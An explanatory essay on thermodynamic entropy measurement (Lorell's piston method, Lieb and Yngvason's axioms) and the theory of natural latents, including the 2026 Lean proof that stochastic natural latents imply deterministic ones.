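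The equation cannot fix the zero of entropy. Taking logarithms gives S₁ + 2S₂ = constant, but the value of the constant is unknown. Suppose the lower gas goes from an entropy of 14 to 10 while each upper gas goes from 10 to 12. The total is 34 before and after. If every entropy were 100 higher, the total would be 334 before and after, and nobody watching the pistons could tell the difference. The experiment can show that one step between curves is twice as large as another, but not that one curve has twice the entropy of another. Connecting the gas to something with a known count, such as a pool of coins, would fix the unit but not the zero. This does not matter for engines, because they depend only on differences in entropy.

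The insulation causes a more serious problem. Lorell describes putting each gas in its own insulated piston before connecting them. If no heat can pass between the gases, the rest of the apparatus is, for each gas, only a wall that moves predictably. The theorem applies to each gas separately, and each gas returns to its starting macrostate on every bounce, so N₁ and N₂ are both constant. Their product is constant too, but this doesn't show how one curve relates to another.

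An example with two equal amounts of helium shows the difference that heat makes. Both start at 300 kelvin in equal volumes, on either side of a movable wall, and the wall shifts until one has half as much space again and the other has half its original space. There are two cases:

| | Expanded gas | Compressed gas | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall blocks heat | 229 K | 476 K | None in either gas |
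| Wall conducts heat | 330 K | 330 K | 0.79 bits per atom passes to the expanded gas |

With a conducting wall, T³ × V₁ × V₂ is constant. The total entropy stays the same, but some of it moves from one gas to the other, which makes a comparison possible. In the three-piston device, if the lower gas moves from curve A to curve B while each upper gas moves from C to D, the step from A to B is twice as large as the step from D to C.

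To fix this, the experimenter should insulate the whole device from its surroundings but let heat pass freely between the pistons. The bounce must be slow enough for the gases to stay at almost the same temperature. If heat crosses a noticeable temperature difference, the total entropy rises and the bouncing dies down, so the experimenter can see the problem.

Lorell may have had something like this in mind, since he lists temperature among the variables through which a gas may interact with the rest of the world. But the argument as written doesn't require any heat transfer.

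### Lieb and Yngvason's construction

Physicists had already worked out how to build an entropy function from macroscopic experiments. Lieb and Yngvason start from a relation between states called accessibility. State Y is accessible from state X if some device can change X into Y and return to its own initial state, with no other effect than raising or lowering a weight. The process can be arbitrarily violent, such as smashing the system with a hammer.

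They then choose a state of low entropy, X₀, and one of high entropy, X₁. To find the entropy of another state X, they consider a kilogram of the substance with a fraction λ in state X₁ and the rest in X₀. The entropy of X is the largest λ for which this kilogram can turn into a kilogram in state X. X₀ therefore has entropy 0 and X₁ has entropy 1, so the choice of reference states sets the zero and the unit. Any other valid entropy function has the form aS + B, where S is the entropy defined here and a is positive, which confirms that Lorell's method leaves two constants undetermined.

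Thermal contact is also central to their theory, although they derive entropy without defining heat. One of their axioms lets two systems reach equilibrium through what they picture as a copper thread. They prove that the curves of equal entropy and equal temperature together determine the entropy up to those two constants. This suggests a simpler repair of Lorell's method, in which one maps the curves of equal entropy for one piston as before, then uses thermal contact to find which of its states are equally hot.

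They also give an example that supports Lorell's idea of varying the number of pistons. If a system has only three states, with entropies of 0, 1 and 3, experiments on two copies cannot rule out entropies of 0, 1 and 4. Experiments on three copies can, because three systems in the middle state have the same total entropy as one in the top state and two in the bottom state if the top entropy is 3, but not if it is 4. Two copies are enough for gases, whose entropy varies continuously, but coins and other systems with finitely many states may need more.

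Lieb and Yngvason's construction takes fifteen axioms and about a hundred pages. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* attributes this partly to how much they set out to prove, including that entropies add and that the entropy function is essentially unique.

Their entropy describes which changes are possible, while Lorell's counts microstates. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), the two agree only if accessibility orders states the same way the counts do, and strongly correlated systems may satisfy the rules for adding and scaling entropy only approximately. Lorell's theorem proves half of what agreement requires, because it shows that a macrostate reached by a predictable process never has fewer microstates than the starting one. Agreement also requires that a macrostate with enough microstates can always be reached. The table of arrangements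 proves this for coins, but nobody can choose the laws of motion for a gas, so for a gas it needs physical evidence.

Once the entropy function of one gas is known, Lorell uses that gas as a reference for others. *Entropy Meters and the Entropy of Non-extensive Systems* (Lieb and Yngvason, 2014) uses a closely similar method. Its "entropy meter" is a well-understood system that changes state while the system under study moves reversibly between a reference state and the state of interest. The change in the meter gives the entropy difference between those two states. The meter and the system may exchange heat, which Lorell's insulated pistons do not allow.

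This method works even for systems that can't be divided into smaller copies of themselves, such as bodies held together by gravity or samples with large surface effects. A small meter can change the state of a large system only slightly, so one has to measure overlapping ranges and join them. For a system away from equilibrium, the meter may give only upper and lower bounds on the entropy. Lieb and Yngvason acknowledge that measuring heat capacities and compressibilities may be more convenient in practice, and their uniqueness theorem guarantees that this gives the same answer.

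### What the measurement requires

Besides the assumptions of the theorem, Lorell states three conditions for measuring entropy in this way:

- The experimenter must be able to prepare the same system repeatedly, so that it follows the same rules each time.
- The parts must interact only through their macroscopic variables, such as pressure, volume and temperature.
- The coupling must make the joint macrostate smaller than it would be for two unconnected systems, while leaving the macrostate of each part as it was.

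Two separate pistons side by side fail the coupling condition because nothing links their volumes. If they are joined, one volume determines the other, so the joint macrostate needs one fewer variable. Locking both pistons in place also reduces the number of variables in the joint macrostate, but volume is then no longer a variable for either gas. Lorell also gives an extreme example of failure, in which two pistons full of fissile gas are so close together that they start a runaway chain reaction. The variables that described each gas alone would no longer describe how the two interact.

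The condition about macroscopic variables also most resembles the theory of natural latents. The three conditions are not sufficient for measurement, because two thermally insulated pistons with linked volumes satisfy all of them but can't be used to compare anything. The coupling must also let entropy pass reversibly from one part to the other, as happens when the coin engine moves 1s between pools.

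Letting heat pass between the gases requires a further assumption, because their volumes and total energy do not determine how they divide that energy. *Compositional thermostatics part 2* (2022) defines a coupling as a relation between the macrostates of the parts and that of the whole, and assigns the whole the largest total entropy that the relation permits. For two gases in thermal contact, total entropy is largest when their temperatures are equal. Lorell's theorem does not imply that the gases will reach this maximum, and Lorell leaves such questions to statistics. An experimenter can avoid the statistics by checking with a thermometer that the gases settle at a common temperature every time.

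## From macrostates to natural latents

Lorell proved the Second Law for any macrostate that meets three conditions, but many useless macrostates meet them. For example, suppose a machine turns over two of ten coins in a row at each step, following a fixed schedule. A display that always reads "coins" meets the conditions, and its entropy is always 10 bits because it fits all 1,024 arrangements. A display that lists the face of every coin also meets them, with an entropy of zero. So does a display that shows only whether the number of heads is odd or even, which turning over two coins never changes. Each reading fits 512 arrangements, so the entropy is 9 bits.

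Counting can therefore test a proposed macrostate, but it gives no reason to prefer temperature to any of these displays. Wentworth and Lorell try to provide one with their theory of natural latents.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell divide some part of the world into pieces X₁, …, Xₙ, usually separated in space or time, and ask two things of a latent Λ. The first is mediation, which means that the pieces are independent once Λ is known:

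P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Their example is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones only by giving evidence about the bias, so they don't improve the predictions of someone who already knows it.

The second is redundancy, which means that each piece alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

The example here is the color of a bike in a photograph, which one can read off any small patch of the bike's frame. A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. The full list of coin faces mediates between the coins, but one can't work out the list from any single coin. The display that always reads "coins" is redundant, because one knows its reading without looking at the coins, but it doesn't mediate between them if they depend on one another.

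The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose some value of a mediator between two patches of the bike left both red and blue possible. The first patch could then be red, and the second could be blue. Since the patches are independent given the mediator, both could happen in the same photograph. But the bike has only one color, and each patch has to show it, so every value of the mediator must determine the color.

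The theorem also has an approximate version, in which each piece may leave a little uncertainty about the redundant variable. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias mediates between the two batches, and the side that comes up more often in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, and the actual figure is about 0.04.

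This leads to a guarantee about translation. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, any mediating latent Bob uses determines it. Only a redundant latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

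Alice's latent need not determine Bob's, since Bob may track many details that Alice ignores. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* extends this uniqueness to the approximate case. But a natural latent need not exist. For example, two coins that land the same way nine times in ten have no exact natural latent, because they are not independent, yet nothing about one can be inferred with certainty from the other.

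Temperature meets both conditions approximately for distant chunks of a gas. Chaotic motion makes the detailed states of the chunks nearly independent once the temperature is known, and the temperature can be estimated very accurately from any one chunk. An observer who knew the speed of every atom in a cubic millimeter of helium, about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms under ordinary conditions, could work out the temperature to about one part in 200 million.

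### The same conditions in Lorell's essay

The parallels between these conditions and *Generalized Stat Mech* are a matter of interpretation. The closest one involves the rule that Lorell uses for two insulated pistons:

N[X₁, X₂ | Y₁, Y₂] = N[X₁ | Y₁] × N[X₂ | Y₂].

The counts multiply when every compatible microstate of one gas can occur with every compatible microstate of the other. If all these combinations are equally probable, the gases are also independent given their macrostates, so the pair (Y₁, Y₂) mediates between them. Without equal probabilities, independence can fail even when the counts multiply. The two coins that usually match are not independent, but they still have 2 × 2 = 4 possible arrangements.

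For unconnected pistons, the pair (Y₁, Y₂) is not redundant, because one gas carries no information about its neighbor's pressure. Coupling can introduce redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the pieces are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Suppose two gases at a known temperature share a ten-liter cylinder, separated by a wall clamped at an unknown position, so that V₁ = 10 − V₂. The wall's position is a natural latent because either gas reveals it and, once it is known, neither gas gives any further information about the other.

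The wall also meets Lorell's condition that a coupling must shrink only the joint macrostate, but that condition is too weak to guarantee a natural latent. Two dials that each show 1, 2 or 3 but never the same number have six joint readings instead of nine, while each dial keeps its full range. If the left dial shows 1, the right could show 2 or 3, and chains of such possible pairs connect every reading to every other. So any quantity that can be read off either dial alone must be a constant, which doesn't explain why the dials never match.

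Macroscopic determinism gives redundancy over time. In Lorell's notation, if the present macrostate fixes the next one, then

y(t+1) = F(g(x(t))) = g(x(t+1)),

leaving out the time labels on F and g. One can therefore work out the next macrostate from either the present microstate or the next one. Mediation is another matter. Under reversible evolution the present microstate fixes the next microstate completely, so the two remain tightly linked even when the macrostate is known. The only exact natural latent between them is the whole microstate.

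Wentworth and Lorell's own example over time is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. In some chains, part of the state almost certainly stays the same for a long time while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The conserved part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and a much later one. The mixing supplies the mediation that Lorell's assumptions lack. For example, if the coin machine picks its pairs at random, after many steps the row shares with its starting arrangement only whether the number of heads is odd or even. The third display is therefore a natural latent between the early row and the late one.

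### When a microstate does not fix its macrostate

Lorell assumes that the macrostate is a function of the microstate. He notes that some people might call this obvious, but he disagrees and leaves his reasons for another post. One possible reason involves temperature. A gas constantly exchanges small amounts of energy with the walls of its container, so the same arrangement of molecules can occur at slightly different wall temperatures. One could instead define the temperature as the estimate calculated from the molecules, which would make it a function of the microstate. But two chunks of the gas would then have slightly different temperatures, and neither temperature would exactly determine the other.

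The same difficulty led Wentworth and Lorell to use two definitions of a natural latent. Each piece almost completely determines a deterministic natural latent. A stochastic natural latent only requires that someone who has seen one piece learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. For Carol's coin, the first 1,000 flips give about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and the second 1,000 add only half a bit, so the bias is roughly a stochastic natural latent. It is not a deterministic one, because its later digits remain unknown. A stochastic latent can also contain pure noise, since appending random digits to it breaks none of the conditions.

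Deterministic latents are easier to work with, and in the exact case one exists whenever a stochastic natural latent does. The possible pairs of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each one, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered the bounty for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with errors not much larger. An obvious approach is to round the stochastic latent. Rounding Carol's bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover from one batch, but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained. The difficulty is to show that some level of rounding always keeps both errors small enough.

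They announced their own proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof replaced the latent with a random one drawn using only one of the two pieces, improved that latent until no error could fall without another rising, and then merged the values that made identical predictions. A reader gave the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. You can't tell the exact temperature from either, but you might be able to tell from either one which of two ranges it is in. Another reader pointed out that this works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

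Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the proof's error bound as part of a project at Dovetail, a research group, but found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that the error in one step could grow without limit. The translation guarantee does not depend on this step, because it requires deterministic redundancy from the start. But without the proof, there is no longer any assurance that the guarantee also covers stochastic latents.

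Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In their numerical searches over pairs of two-valued variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They also noted that three simple latents are always available: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. These are not always good enough. A commenter gave the example of two strings of random bits that share their first half and nothing else. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but all three simple latents have large errors.

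Harwood and Gillen thought that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in a year or two. It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof that language models had helped to produce over about a month of experiments. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two variables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some deterministic function Γ of those variables satisfies

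I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)].

Here I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B give about each other when C is known. The left-hand side adds up the errors of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the right-hand side adds up the errors of Λ as a stochastic one. A reader who had independently formalized the conjecture before the proof appeared confirmed that the proof also covers the reader's version. Lorell hoped for a simpler proof that would explain why the result is true, and did not write this one out in prose.

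The first proof gave C = 1,771. Commenters soon lowered this to 698, using Anthropic's model Fable, and then to 96. Another reader used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 to prove a bound for any number of variables. The true constant is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

The size of the constant C matters in practice. For Carol's two batches, the errors of the bias as a stochastic latent add up to about one bit, half a bit for each batch. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. A latent that never changes does better, with an error of about 3.9 bits. For this example, which is close to the authors' example of a die, the theorem improves on that only if C is below 3.9. More flips help very slowly, because the second batch adds about half a bit however large the batches are. The theorem is more useful when the errors of the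 stochastic latent are close to zero, as they would be if the coin could have only a few possible biases and Carol flipped it many times.

### What survives chaos

Neither the proof nor the paper shows where natural latents come from. Wentworth's *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* suggests an answer. It starts from the familiar point that chaos in a gas ruins all long-range predictions except those about conserved quantities. Early measurements still carry information about the future, but only about combinations of the leading and trailing digits of each molecule's position. They reveal almost nothing about the leading digits alone, which describe the large-scale motion.

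Wentworth then argues that losing nearly all one's information is normal. For example, a function might take a million bits and return one, with a coin flip deciding its output for each possible input. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits still has 2⁵⁰ possible inputs left, about 10¹⁵. Almost exactly half of them give the output 1, with a typical imbalance of about one part in 67 million, so the 999,950 known bits provide less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output.

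Nearly all functions behave like this, but counting heads does not. If 50 fair coins out of a million are hidden, the total is still known to within about 3.5 heads. Wentworth proposes that natural concepts come from such insensitive functions, since some inputs are always unknown. *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* makes the same point about language. Alice can teach Bob the word "apple" only if they usually agree on what is an apple, even though they never receive exactly the same sensory data.

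Wentworth does not define insensitivity precisely, and the comments show why that matters. One reader linked conserved quantities to symmetries in the laws of physics. Another objected with a counterexample, a long row of fair coins in which the laws of physics turn over a random but even number of coins at each step. The parity of the number of heads (whether it is odd or even) never changes, yet it is as sensitive as a quantity can be, because hiding one coin makes it completely unpredictable. Parity also fails as a natural latent over the coins. All the coins but one give no information about it, and once it is known, those same coins determine the last one. The first reader replied that parity plays exactly the same role for this row as energy does for a gas.

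Both are right, but they divide the system into different pieces. Whether a row is odd or even is a natural latent between an early row and a late row, since either row reveals it and the rows share nothing else, but it is not a natural latent between the coins of a single row. Energy is a natural latent in both cases, because one can estimate it either from part of the gas or from the whole gas at another time. So being conserved isn't enough to make a quantity a concept that different minds would share. They also need to be able to learn it from part of the system, because most observers only ever see a part.

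### Whose measurements?

The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further than the translation theorem by claiming that the world is full of such quantities and that very different minds will find them. *The Plan − 2025 Update* therefore splits the remaining work into a "territory-first" part, about the world, and a "mind-first" part.

Critics object that even for a gas, somebody has to choose the macrostates by deciding how finely to divide positions and velocities, which instruments to use and at what scale to look. Physics uses different concepts at different scales, such as rays of light for a camera lens and waves for the colors of a soap film, and the step from one to the other is not always smooth. On this view, the similarity between neural networks is weak evidence, since most of them learned from photographs and text that humans produced at a human scale. They may have converged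 on human habits of description instead of the structure of the world.

Natural latents do not require a single correct scale. Different variables can be natural over different pieces of the world, so one can be natural over millimeters and another over miles. Some of the choices also matter less than they seem to. Dividing the positions and velocities of a classical gas more finely adds the same amount to the entropy of every macrostate, so the differences in entropy between macrostates do not change. An observer's goals matter less too, because even someone who cares only about where one molecule will be in a minute cannot use early measurements of the gas to predict much beyond what its temperature and volume imply.

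This answer covers differences in scale and interest, but not differences in what observers can measure. In Hahn's spin-echo experiment, an observer without the radio pulse finds no trace of the spins' earlier order, while an observer with the pulse can restore it. The two would find different natural latents between the early and late states because they have access to different variables. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on which variables to predict and how to divide them. How far humans and other minds meet that condition is an empirical question, and networks trained on human data are poor evidence about minds with other senses.
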